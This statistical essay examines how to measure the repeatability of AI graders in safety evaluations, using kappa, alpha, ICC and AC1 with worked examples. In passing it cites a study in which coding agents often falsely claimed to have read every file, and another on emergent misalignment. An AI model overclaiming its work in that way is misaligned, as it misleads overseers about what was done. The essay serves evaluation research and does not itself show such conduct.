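*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports unanimity and pairwise agreement for a grader that decided three times whether a response met a given criterion. Averaged over three datasets, unanimity was 92.4 percent and pairwise agreement was 94.9 percent, as the formula predicts. The majority share works out to 97.5 percent. Chance-corrected agreement was also high, at 0.87. The reported figures imply that the rarer verdict made up roughly a quarter to a third of the total, so the agreement expected by chance was well below 100 percent.

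Readers can make a similar check whenever a study publishes how often each verdict occurred. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether coding agents are honest about how many files they have read. Claude Opus 4.8 graded 774 incomplete reviews eight times each, deciding whether the agent admitted that it had not read everything, left this unmentioned or falsely claimed to have read everything. All eight verdicts matched on 91.1 percent of the reviews. On average, 97.7 percent of a review's verdicts matched its most common one.

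About 19 percent of the verdicts were admissions, 28 percent omissions and 53 percent false claims. Random verdicts in those proportions would be unanimous on less than 1 percent of reviews and have an average majority share of about 58 percent, so the grader was clearly responding to the reviews. Most of the split decisions, 43 of 69, were between omission and false claim. If none of those 43 included an admission, merging the two categories into "misleading" would raise the share of unanimous reviews to about 97 percent, but would also raise the share expected by chance to about 19 percent.

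Comparisons are misleading when the two figures use different measures. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compares its graders' 86 percent consistency with 81 percent agreement among human evaluators on another benchmark. The 86 percent is a majority share. The same verdicts would have a pairwise agreement between about 76 and 86 percent, depending on how the changes in verdict were spread across the tasks, so the graders' agreement may not exceed the human figure. The human figure also measures agreement between different people, which is harder to achieve than agreement between one grader's repeated verdicts. The paper uses 50 percent as its random baseline, but 50 tosses of a fair coin have an average majority share of about 56 percent.

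### A benchmark that regraded 52 submissions four times

*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, illustrates what a reader can and can't learn from unanimity alone. Lee, Kim and colleagues asked AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A grader examined each submission's paper, code and logs, and answered a long list of questions that the original scientists had reviewed. The questions covered three conditions: integrity (the work is honest), completeness (everything required is there) and sufficiency (the results meet the scientist's standard). To pass a condition, a submission had to pass every question under it.

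To choose a grader, Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times. They counted how often each model's four runs all agreed.

| Decision | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Passes integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Passes integrity and completeness | 100% | 78.8% |
| Passes all three conditions | 100% | 98.1% |
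| Rating on a single integrity question | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Rating on any other single question | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Lee and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra the default grader because its decisions about whole submissions were more reproducible. They also point out that its two perfect scores are partly uninformative, since it never passed a submission on both integrity and completeness, and repeated verdicts necessarily agree when they are all fails.

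The 98.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, or 51 of 52 submissions, may be just as uninformative. If the remaining submission passed in one of its four runs and no other submission ever passed, the grader gave one pass in 208 verdicts. A random grader with that pass rate would also be unanimous on 98.1 percent of submissions.

The integrity figures are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues do not give pass rates for the 52 submissions. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts were unanimous on 45 and split on 7. If it failed all 45 every time and passed each of the other 7 once, the pass rate would be 3.4 percent and chance unanimity would be 87 percent, so the reported 86.5 percent would be no better than chance. If it instead passed 10 of the 45 every time, failed the other 35 every time, and passed each of the 7 split submissions twice, the pass rate would be 26 percent and chance unanimity only 31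 percent, so the same 86.5 percent would be strong evidence of reliability.

The full benchmark makes the favourable case more likely. GPT-6 Astra's majority verdict passed 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity, or 16 percent, and at that rate four runs would all agree by chance about 51 percent of the time. But all 21 came from three of the nine agents, so the pass rate among the 52 depends heavily on which agents wrote them.

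The comparison between the graders has the same gap. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 11 submissions mixed verdicts on integrity and completeness, so it passed each at least once, while GPT-6 Astra passed none. More passes lower the unanimity expected by chance, which could account for part of Claude's lower score. GPT-6 Astra's decisions were more repeatable on these 52 submissions, but that does not show that it was better at telling good submissions from bad ones.

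If readers knew how many submissions passed in none, one, two, three and all four runs, for each grader and each pass/fail decision, they could calculate the pass rate, all three measures of self-consistency and their chance levels. The overall grade and the ratings on single questions can take more than two values, so for these readers would also need to know how often the grader gave each value.

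## Computing kappa, alpha and test-retest coefficients

Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha all correct for chance agreement but calculate it differently. For two ordinary reruns of one grader, the four values are usually almost identical. They can differ more when one run flags more items than the other, when verdicts are missing, or when there are few items.

### Four ways to calculate chance agreement

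Let q₁ be the share of items that the first run flags, q₂ the share that the second run flags, and q the flag rate over all runs together.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) | two |
| Scott's pi | q² + (1 − q)² | two |
| Fleiss' kappa | q² + (1 − q)² | two or more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | probability that two verdicts match when drawn from the whole pool without replacement | two or more, with gaps allowed |

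In the running example (a = 10, b = 10, c = 10, d = 170), both runs have the same flag rate, so kappa and pi are both 0.444, the chance-corrected value already calculated.

For alpha, imagine all 400 verdicts in a hat, 40 flags and 360 non-flags. Someone draws one verdict and then a second without putting the first back. The two differ with probability

2 × 40 × 360 / (400 × 399) = 18.05 percent.

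The two runs differed on 10 percent of items, so alpha is 1 − 10/18.05 = 0.446. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a shortcut for two runs with yes/no verdicts:

alpha = 1 − (verdicts − 1) × disagreements / (flags × non-flags) = 1 − 399 × 20 / (40 × 360) = 0.446.

Alpha is slightly higher than pi because removing the first verdict before drawing the second makes a mismatch slightly more likely. The effect is negligible with 400 verdicts. It is larger in one of Krippendorff's examples, where two observers classify ten items and agree on six. Alpha is 0.095, while pi would be 0.048. Both are close to zero, so the conclusion is the same.

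*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) points out that the name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading, because the coefficient generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. With two runs, it equals pi. The paper also compares Fleiss' kappa with alpha on simulated data, using 50 to 200 items, three to ten raters and two to five categories. Their true values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. A team with complete data can use either coefficient, provided that it says which.

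### When one run flags more than the other

Suppose the 20 disagreements had all been on one side, with counts of 10, 20, 0 and 170. The first run now flags 30 responses and the second flags 10 of those 30. Raw agreement is still 90 percent and the pooled flag rate is still 10 percent.

| Coefficient | Counts 10, 10, 10, 170 | Counts 10, 20, 0, 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.444 | 0.459 |
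| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Phi | 0.444 | 0.546 |

Phi, in the last row, is the ordinary correlation between the two runs when a flag counts as 1 and a non-flag as 0. For a two-by-two table it is

phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

which for the lopsided table gives 1,700 / √(30 × 170 × 10 × 190) = 0.546.

Kappa is higher than pi here because two sets of verdicts with different flag rates agree by chance less often than two sets that both have the average rate. The difference in chance agreement is half the squared difference between the flag rates. In this example it is (0.15 − 0.05)² / 2 = 0.005, so chance agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.815. Kappa therefore equals pi when the flag rates are the same and exceeds it when they differ.

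For this evaluation, kappa and phi should be lower in the lopsided case than in the original table, but both are higher. The chatbot passes if the grader flags 20 or fewer responses. It passes both runs in the original table, but in the lopsided case it fails the first run with 30 flags and passes the second with 10.

For interchangeable runs, any difference between q₁ and q₂ is noise, so the pooled rate gives a better estimate of chance agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes Fleiss' kappa as meant for raters chosen at random from a larger group. Reruns fit that description well because each is one of many runs the grader could have produced.

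It is worth checking first that the runs really are interchangeable. If they are, each disagreement is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Twenty disagreements would all land on one side about twice in a million tries, so the lopsided table would be strong evidence that something had changed, perhaps the model behind the provider's interface. A split of 15 to 5 or worse happens by chance about 4 percent of the time. (Statisticians call this comparison of b and c McNemar's test.)

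A team comparing two model versions expects the flag rate to change, and may care about that change most. Pi and alpha are the same in both columns, so they don't show it. Kappa and phi change, but in a direction that most readers would take for an improvement. The team should report both flag rates next to the coefficient, along with b and c, which show whether the new version dropped old flags, added new ones or did both.

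The choice of coefficient rarely changes the conclusion about a grader. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 altered test cases for unintended changes. One answered yes for 19 percent of them and the other for 8 percent. Kappa was −0.04 and alpha was −0.07, so by either coefficient the raters agreed no more than chance would predict.

### More than two runs

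Suppose the team runs the grader five times on the 200 responses and counts how many flags each response receives. The five runs form ten pairs, which give ten separate Cohen's kappas. Fleiss' kappa and alpha combine all the pairs into one number.

| Flags out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 155 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Disagreeing pairs per item | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

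An item with k flags has k × (5 − k) disagreeing pairs, because each flag disagrees with each non-flag. The calculation then has four steps.

1. **Flag rate.** The items received 18 + 24 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 100 flags out of 1,000 verdicts, so q is 10 percent.
2. **Raw agreement.** There are 72 + 72 + 36 + 20 = 200 disagreeing pairs out of 2,000, so raw agreement is 90 percent.
3. **Fleiss' kappa.** Chance agreement is 0.82, and (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.444.
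4. **Alpha.** Divide the number of disagreeing pairs by the number of runs minus one, which gives 200 / 4 = 50. Then alpha = 1 − 999 × 50 / (100 × 900) = 0.445.

Dividing in the fourth step keeps an item from gaining weight just because its verdicts form many pairs. The coefficients match those of the two-run table because two runs picked at random from these five would, on average, produce exactly that table.

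### Missing verdicts

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts for every item, so the team must drop any item with even one unreadable answer. Alpha keeps any item with at least two verdicts, since a single verdict has nothing to be compared with. An item with m verdicts, k of them flags, contributes k(m − k) / (m − 1) to the disagreement total.

Suppose three of the 200 items have gaps:

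- An item with two flags has lost one of its non-flags. It now has two flags out of four and contributes 2 × 2 / 3 = 1.33 instead of 1.5.
- An item with five flags has lost one. It still contributes nothing, because the other four agree.
- An item with no flags has lost four verdicts, so the team drops the fifth.

That leaves 993 usable verdicts, 99 of them flags and 894 not, with a disagreement total of 49.83. Alpha is 1 − 992 × 49.83 / (99 × 894) = 0.441, almost the same as before. Fleiss' kappa falls further than alpha, to 0.424 on the 197 complete items, mainly because the team had to drop one of only four items that every run flagged.

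Zapf and colleagues tested the effect of missing verdicts by deleting verdicts at random from simulated data. In the scenario closest to a rerun study, five raters gave yes/no verdicts on 100 items. Alpha stayed within 1 percent of its true value even with half the verdicts missing. Fleiss' kappa was off by 1.4 percent with a quarter missing and by 26 percent with half missing. The larger error is unsurprising, since only about three of the 100 items would still have all five verdicts.

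Neither coefficient can make up for verdicts that are missing because a safety filter blocked the most harmful responses.

### What the coefficient estimates

Suppose the grader flags item i with the same probability pᵢ in every run. For a flat refusal pᵢ is close to 0, and for the response about monitoring apps it might be 0.5. The average of pᵢ over all items is the flag rate, q. Suppose also that, given pᵢ, the verdicts on an item are independent across runs.

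A single verdict, coded as 1 or 0, has variance q(1 − q). Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variance of any yes/no outcome splits into two parts, which for a grader are

q(1 − q) = Var(p) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Var(p) comes from real differences between items in how likely the grader is to flag them. The other part is noise within items. Two runs disagree on item i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so

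observed disagreement = 2 × [q(1 − q) − Var(p)],

chance disagreement = 2 × q(1 − q).

The pooled coefficient, written κ here, is one minus the ratio of these two:

κ = Var(p) / [q(1 − q)].

This is reliability as defined at the start, and statisticians call it the intraclass correlation. In the running example q(1 − q) is 0.09, so a coefficient of 0.444 means Var(p) is about 0.04 and the standard deviation of pᵢ is about 0.2.

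The same assumptions explain why the coefficient is linked to the share of flags that a second run repeats. Both runs flag item i with probability pᵢ², and the average of pᵢ² is Var(p) + q². Dividing by q gives

probability of a repeat flag = q + κ(1 − q),

which is again 50 percent in the running example.

Saved replies and reused seeds violate the independence assumption and can raise the coefficient to as high as 1, even for a grader that answers every hard item at random. A model update between runs changes pᵢ itself, so the coefficient reflects both noise and the update, and a low value could come from either.

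When one request contains several items, the verdict on one can also influence the next. If the items stay in the same order, that influence repeats in every run and looks like a real difference between items. Graders otherwise satisfy the independence assumption more easily than people do, because a person may remember a case from last week, while a grader that receives one item per request carries nothing over from earlier requests.

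### Guessing on unclear items

*The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) models a single rater who repeats yes/no ratings. It divides items into clear ones, which always get the same rating, and unclear ones, where the rater says yes with some fixed probability. Kappa equals the share of clear items only if that probability matches the overall rate of yes ratings. Without that match, a kappa of 0.44 does not mean that the grader properly judged 44 percent of the items and guessed on the rest.

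Otherwise the true share can be quite different. Each row of the next table describes a grader that would produce the same counts of 10, 10, 10 and 170 on average, and therefore the same kappa.

| Chance of a flag on an unclear item | Unclear items | Always flagged | Never flagged | Of 10 items flagged twice, a third run flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 9 | 80 | 9 |
| 33% | 45 | 5 | 150 | 6 or 7 |
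| 50% | 40 | 0 | 160 | 5 |

In the first row, 44 percent of the items are clear. In the last row, 80 percent are clear, but the grader flags no item reliably, and every flag comes from a coin toss. Two runs are not enough to distinguish these graders. A third run can help, as the last column shows, although ten items are too few for a firm answer.

The first row is probably the least realistic for an AI grader. Guggenmoos-Holzmann argues that someone filling in a questionnaire has little idea how often other people answer yes, so there is no reason to expect that person's guesses to follow the overall rate. A grader that sees one response at a time is in the same position. If its guesses on borderline items are closer to 50–50 than the flag rate is, kappa will be lower than the share of items it judges consistently.

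Kappa can also overstate the share of clear specimens. In one of Guggenmoos-Holzmann's examples, a pathologist examined 70 prostate biopsies for cancer three times, in random order and no more than one specimen a day. Kappa for the three readings was 0.79. But of the 11 specimens with mixed readings, nine were positive once and only two were positive twice, which suggests that the pathologist leaned towards "no" when unsure. A model that estimated this tendency from the data put the share of clear specimens at 0.65. That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.20, but it could not have been made with only two readings per specimen.

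The variance interpretation still holds, and all three graders in the table have the same Var(p) and the same 50 percent probability of a repeat flag. But a team can raise the coefficient without making any item clearer. If it adds the instruction "if in doubt, answer no" to the grader in the second row, so that the grader flags unclear items only 2 percent of the time, the coefficient rises from 0.44 to 0.85. The same 45 items remain unclear and the flag rate falls from 10 to 3 percent, which may well make the grader worse for a safety evaluation.

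### Phi and the intraclass correlation as test-retest coefficients

Psychologists measure test-retest reliability by giving the same people a test twice and correlating the two sets of scores. For yes/no verdicts, that correlation is phi. Phi equals pi when both runs flag equally often, and it can be much higher when they don't.

The intraclass correlation is the other common choice, and it also works for numerical scores. The simplest version compares the variation between items with the variation within them. For n items and r runs,

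B = r × sum of (item's average − q)² / (n − 1),

W = sum of (verdict − item's average)² / [n(r − 1)],

intraclass correlation = (B − W) / [B + (r − 1)W].

In the running example, 10 items have an average verdict of 1, 20 have an average of 0.5 and 170 have an average of 0. This gives

B = 2 × (10 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 170 × 0.01) / 199 = 0.13065.

Each of the 20 disagreements adds 0.25 + 0.25 to the sum in W, so W = 10 / 200 = 0.05. The intraclass correlation is 0.08065 / 0.18065 = 0.446, practically the same as alpha.

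Studies use several versions of this coefficient, which differ in how they treat a shift between runs. The table gives the value of each version for the two sets of counts.

| Version | Shift between runs | 10, 10, 10, 170 | 10, 20, 0, 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1), as above | counts as noise | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| ICC(2,1) | counts as disagreement, estimated separately | 0.446 | 0.461 |
| ICC(3,1) | ignored | 0.444 | 0.486 |

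ICC(1,1) suits reruns with nothing changed, for the same reason that pi does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses ICC(2,1) for its 50 trials per question. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "test-retest" which formula a study used. Norman and colleagues, for example, define it only as a judge's agreement with itself across independent re-evaluations.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used an intraclass correlation, ICC(3,1), to check the consistency of a safety grader. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how well aligned each response was, from 0 to 10. For the consistency check, it scored 100 responses three times each at temperature 0. The ICC was 0.977, and 94 percent of the responses received the same score all three times.

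This is good evidence that the grader's scores were repeatable on that sample, but the sample was favourable. Schreiber and Goldstein balanced it across the scale, with 33 low, 34 middling and 33 high scores, which makes the differences between items large. If the items had varied only a tenth as much and the noise had stayed the same, the coefficient would have been about 0.81. The six scores that changed also seem to have changed a lot. The standard deviation across the three runs averaged 0.09 over all 100 responses, so it must have averaged about 1.5 over those six.

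After conversion to yes/no verdicts, the same 94 percent could give different chance-corrected values depending on the flag rate. Suppose the team counts low scores as flags and all six changes cross the cut-off. Three-run unanimity of 94 percent then corresponds to pairwise agreement of 96 percent. The chance-corrected value would be 0.91 at a flag rate of one third and 0.58 at a flag rate of 5 percent.

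Schreiber and Goldstein also had GPT-4.1-mini score the same responses. Alpha for numerical scores was only 0.63 between the two graders, and their scores differed by 2.27 points on average. The right scores were therefore still quite uncertain, even with a test-retest coefficient near 1.

Cronbach's alpha, called KR-20 when the verdicts are yes/no, needs only one run. It measures how strongly results on a test's questions correlate with each other, and is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on a set of responses, marked against a list of yes/no criteria. The correct verdicts, which by definition contain no grading errors, gave 0.5231, so the coefficient reflected the responses and criteria and gave almost no information about the grader.

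### When every verdict is the same

Suppose that both runs flag none of the 200 responses. Raw agreement is 100 percent, and it may seem natural to report a coefficient of 1. But chance agreement is also 100 percent, so the formula gives

(1 − 1) / (1 − 1) = 0 / 0,

which has no value. The variance formula breaks down in the same way, because there is no variation in the verdicts to divide between items and noise.

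Alpha is also undefined here, because it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, and both are 0. *ReCal error log entry #1* (2008), a note on software that calculates these coefficients, originally said that alpha escapes the problem, since an observed disagreement of 0 seemed to make alpha 1. The note was corrected in 2009, but the mistake still appears. On another of the 100-case checks in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, both raters answered yes every time, and the paper reports no value for kappa but an alpha of 1.00.

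The undefined result reflects a real lack of evidence. In a set with no harmful responses, a grader that recognises harmful help perfectly would flag nothing, and so would a grader that answers "no" to everything, so the data cannot distinguish them. There is still little evidence when only one response is flagged, because kappa and alpha then depend entirely on that response. Both are exactly 0 if only one of the two runs flags it, and 1 if both do.

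Software packages differ in how they handle a criterion that the grader never flagged, so a team should check what its own script does. By default, scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score*, a widely used Python function, returns "not a number" and issues a warning. Since version 1.9, it has also let the user choose a replacement value. Setting that value to 1 would be a serious mistake in an evaluation with many criteria, because every criterion that the grader never flagged would count as perfectly reliable and raise the average. It is better to leave those criteria out of the average, as long as the team reports how many there were. To learn anything about the grader's reliability on them, the team has to add responses that the grader might flag.

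## Reading a low coefficient when almost every verdict is the same

In the running example, the two runs agree on 90 percent of the responses, but kappa is 0.44. The gap can be much wider when one verdict is very rare. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a table in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people (94.4 percent), but Scott's pi is −0.03.

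Statisticians have argued about such results for decades. Some think kappa and pi are too low in these cases, because they drop when one verdict is rare, which the raters don't control. Others think a measure of reliability should drop when that happens. Flags are usually rare in safety evaluations, so a team that ignores the dispute can end up choosing whichever coefficient makes its grader look better.

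### The two paradoxes

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. First, kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, if nearly all the verdicts are the same. Second, at the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher for two raters who say "yes" at different rates than for two who say it equally often.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed measuring the two influences separately in 1993. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, review their proposal, which uses two indices:

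prevalence index = (a − d) / n,

bias index = (b − c) / n.

The chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is then

chance agreement = ½ × (1 + prevalence index² − bias index²).

In the running example, the prevalence index is (10 − 170) / 200 = −0.8 and the bias index is 0, which again gives a chance agreement of 82 percent. The formula explains both paradoxes. Lopsided verdicts raise chance agreement and so lower kappa, while a difference between the raters' yes rates has the opposite effect because the bias term is subtracted. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that the second paradox also occurs with more than two categories.

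Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates the second paradox with two imaginary studies of 100 people, each with 60 percent agreement between two raters. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater calls 60 people positive and the other calls 70, but 0.26 when they call 60 and 30 positive.

Pi and alpha avoid this problem in reruns of one grader because they use the pooled flag rate. Pi also rises in Gwet's example, from 0.12 to 0.19, but only because the pooled share of positives falls from 65 to 45 percent, closer to one half. The first paradox affects kappa, pi and alpha, and most of the dispute is about it.

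### One grader, two sets of items

Suppose a grader wrongly clears 5 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and that its errors in one run are independent of its errors in the next. Two runs agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent.

This is true of every item, so raw agreement doesn't depend on how many items are unsafe. The table shows the expected results for two sets of 10,000 responses.

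| | Half of the items are unsafe | 2 percent are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs flag | 4,525 | 205 |
| Only one run flags | 950 | 950 |
| Neither run flags | 4,525 | 8,845 |
| Flag rate | 50% | 6.8% |
| Raw agreement | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 28% |

If P is the share of items that are unsafe, the variance formula for the coefficient becomes

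κ = P(1 − P) × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)² / [q(1 − q)].

The error rates are the same in both columns, and only P and the flag rate q differ. Kappa still falls from 0.81 to 0.25, so the reliability it measures is not a fixed property of the grader. The share of flags that are right also falls, from 95 to 28 percent, and raw agreement does not reflect that drop.

### The case that kappa is too low

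Gwet objects that kappa assumes raters guess on every item, when real raters guess only on some. A grader that reads a flat refusal and answers "no" on both runs isn't guessing either time. Yet in the running example, kappa attributes 82 of the 90 percentage points of agreement to chance.

In Gwet's alternative, chance agreement occurs only when at least one rater guesses. A guess is the toss of a fair coin, so half of these cases end in agreement. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by 4q(1 − q), the variance of the verdicts divided by the largest value it could have. Chance agreement is then half of that, and the coefficient, called AC1, is

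AC1 = [raw agreement − 2q(1 − q)] / [1 − 2q(1 − q)].

Chance agreement in AC1 can never exceed 50 percent, whereas in kappa it approaches 100 percent as flags become rare.

The grader with 5 percent errors is a good test, because it could be exactly the kind of rater that Gwet has in mind. Suppose it guesses on a random 10 percent of items in each run and is right about the rest. Half of the guesses are wrong, which gives an error rate of 5 percent. Neither run guesses on 81 percent of the items. At least one run guesses on the other 19 percent, and half of those, 9.5 percent, become chance agreements. Gwet defines true reliability as the agreement reached without guessing, as a share of the items that remain once the chance agreements are removed:

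0.81 / (1 − 0.095) = 0.895.

On the set with 2 percent unsafe items, AC1 is 0.89, so it is almost exactly right by this definition, while kappa is 0.25. (On the other set both coefficients are 0.81, which is somewhat too low.)

Gwet (2002) objects to the direction in which kappa changes as positive cases become rarer, not to the fact that it depends on how common they are. If raters recognise both kinds of case well, common sense suggests that they should look reliable whichever kind is more common. For two raters who each misclassify 10 percent of positive cases and 10 percent of negative cases, Gwet calculates a kappa of 0.64 when half of the cases are positive, 0.39 when a tenth are, and 0.07 when one in a hundred is. Over the same range, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.74 and then 0.78.

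The same pattern occurs with real patients. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, had pairs of raters diagnose personality disorders from interviews held four to six weeks apart. One pair agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients, which gave a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87. They worry that clinicians will lose confidence in a measure with poor reported reliability, and recommend AC1 partly because it stays close to the percentage of agreement.

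### The case that the low value is a warning

*Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) defines kappa for a whole population rather than as a formula applied to a table. Under this definition, kappa is a reliability, meaning the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from real differences between the items rated. It therefore depends on how much those items differ. In the set with 2 percent unsafe items, 9,800 of the 10,000 responses are safe, and three quarters of the variance in the verdicts is noise.

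That noise affects anything the team does with the flags. Each run flags 680 responses on average, of which 190 are unsafe and 490 are false alarms. If the team reports the flag rate as the share of unsafe responses, it will report more than three times the true figure. The false alarms also make differences between chatbots look smaller. A second chatbot that is unsafe twice as often, on 4 percent of items, would have a flag rate of 8.6 percent, only about a quarter higher than the first chatbot's 6.8 percent.

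In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), Thompson and Walter concluded that kappa can sometimes indicate validity as well as reliability, because it reflects how much misclassification distorts the odds ratio, a measure of the difference between groups. They also warned that the errors in the two measurements may not be independent.

Gwet's own calculation can be used against AC1. When the false positive and false negative rates are both 10 percent, AC1 reaches its maximum of 0.78 if there are no positive cases and every positive rating is wrong. Kappa is correctly 0 in that case, though Gwet finds this difficult to explain. When every item is safe, a grader with a 10 percent false positive rate is flagging a tenth of the items at random, and its verdicts can't reflect any difference in safety between items, because there is none.

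Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain why the two coefficients move in opposite directions. AC1 subtracts 2q(1 − q), which is the probability that two independent raters with the same flag rate *disagree*. This falls as flags become rarer, so AC1 subtracts less just when high agreement is easier to reach by chance. Vach and Gerke also question Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured bias against a "true" value taken from the model behind AC1, which favored AC1. Vach had already defended kappa in a 2005 paper, *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*.

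For the set with 2 percent unsafe items, an AC1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.25 can both be correct. AC1 measures how often the grader reaches a verdict without guessing, if Gwet's assumptions hold, and kappa measures how well the verdicts separate one item from another. A safety evaluation uses a grader to separate items, so the argument for kappa is stronger here.

A medical example presented as evidence for AC1 supports the same point. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. For the question of whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, the paper reports agreement of 84.2 percent, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. It concludes that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

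AC1 should not be higher than the raw agreement it corrects. The figures are consistent if 84.2 percent is the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed, which is 48 trials. Pairwise agreement is then 89.5 percent, which gives an AC1 of 0.88. The evaluators answered "community" 4, 0 and 6 times. Those ten answers were spread over the nine trials without unanimity, so two evaluators chose "community" for the same trial only once. Kappa is near zero because the evaluators hardly ever agreed on which trials had randomised communities.

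For another question, about the trial's design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one, which is a good reason for a reliability coefficient to be low.

### What a low kappa leaves open

Different kinds of grader error can produce the same low kappa. Suppose another grader never flags a safe response but catches only about a quarter of the unsafe ones, at random. With 2 percent unsafe items, its kappa is also 0.25, although every one of its flags is right. The flag rates give a clue, since this grader flags 0.5 percent of items and the first one flags 6.8 percent. But someone has to check a sample of a grader's verdicts to find out which errors it makes.

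A high kappa does not prove that the flags are right, either. The kappa of 0.25 assumes that errors in different runs are independent. If the grader made the same errors in every run, raw agreement and kappa would both be perfect, but still only 28 percent of the flags would be right.

Kappa can be high even when flags are rare. In the example, cutting false alarms from 5 to 0.5 percent of safe items raises kappa from 0.25 to 0.75 and the share of flags that are right to 79 percent. Eliminating the misses instead would raise kappa only to 0.28. When unsafe items are this rare, a 5 percent false alarm rate produces most of the flags, so false alarms are the errors to reduce.

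Kraemer suggests combining several unreliable diagnoses, and this works well for the grader with independent errors. Of the 205 items that both runs flag, about 88 percent are unsafe. Of the 950 that only one run flags, 19 (2 percent) are unsafe, the same rate as in the whole set. A team that acted only on items flagged twice would miss about a tenth of the unsafe items. If the errors repeat from run to run, a second flag adds much less evidence that an item is unsafe.

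### Testing the alternatives on a random grader

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin also proposed a "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa", or PABAK:

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1.

For yes/no verdicts, this is the coefficient Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein introduced in 1954. It compares the grader with a fair coin, whatever the flag rate.

A different approach is to calculate agreement separately for each verdict:

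positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c),

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c).

The table applies all of these measures to five pairs of runs. The first pair comes from the random grader that reaches 90 percent agreement by flagging about 5 percent of items. The last pair is an example from Vach and Gerke with the two verdicts swapped. Each run flags 10 percent of items, but the two runs never flag the same item, so their agreement is the lowest possible at that flag rate.

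| Pair of runs | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grader | 90% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 5% | 95% |
| Running example | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 50% | 94% |
| 5% errors, 2% of items unsafe | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 30% | 95% |
| 5% errors, half of items unsafe | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| No flags in common | 80% | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0% | 89% |

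PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. It is 0.80 whenever raw agreement is 90 percent, so reporting it alongside raw agreement adds no information. Its adjustment consists of ignoring the flag rate, though readers may assume from the name "adjusted kappa" that it solves the problem of rare flags.

In the running example, AC1 is slightly higher for the random grader than for the real grader, although raw agreement is the same. It is also practically the same for the random grader as for the grader that is right 95 percent of the time. This happens because Gwet's model treats guesses as tosses of a fair coin, so a low flag rate implies little guessing. A grader that guesses "no" 95 percent of the time violates that assumption, and AC1 counts its guesses as certain verdicts. A high AC1 therefore can't rule out that the flags are random.

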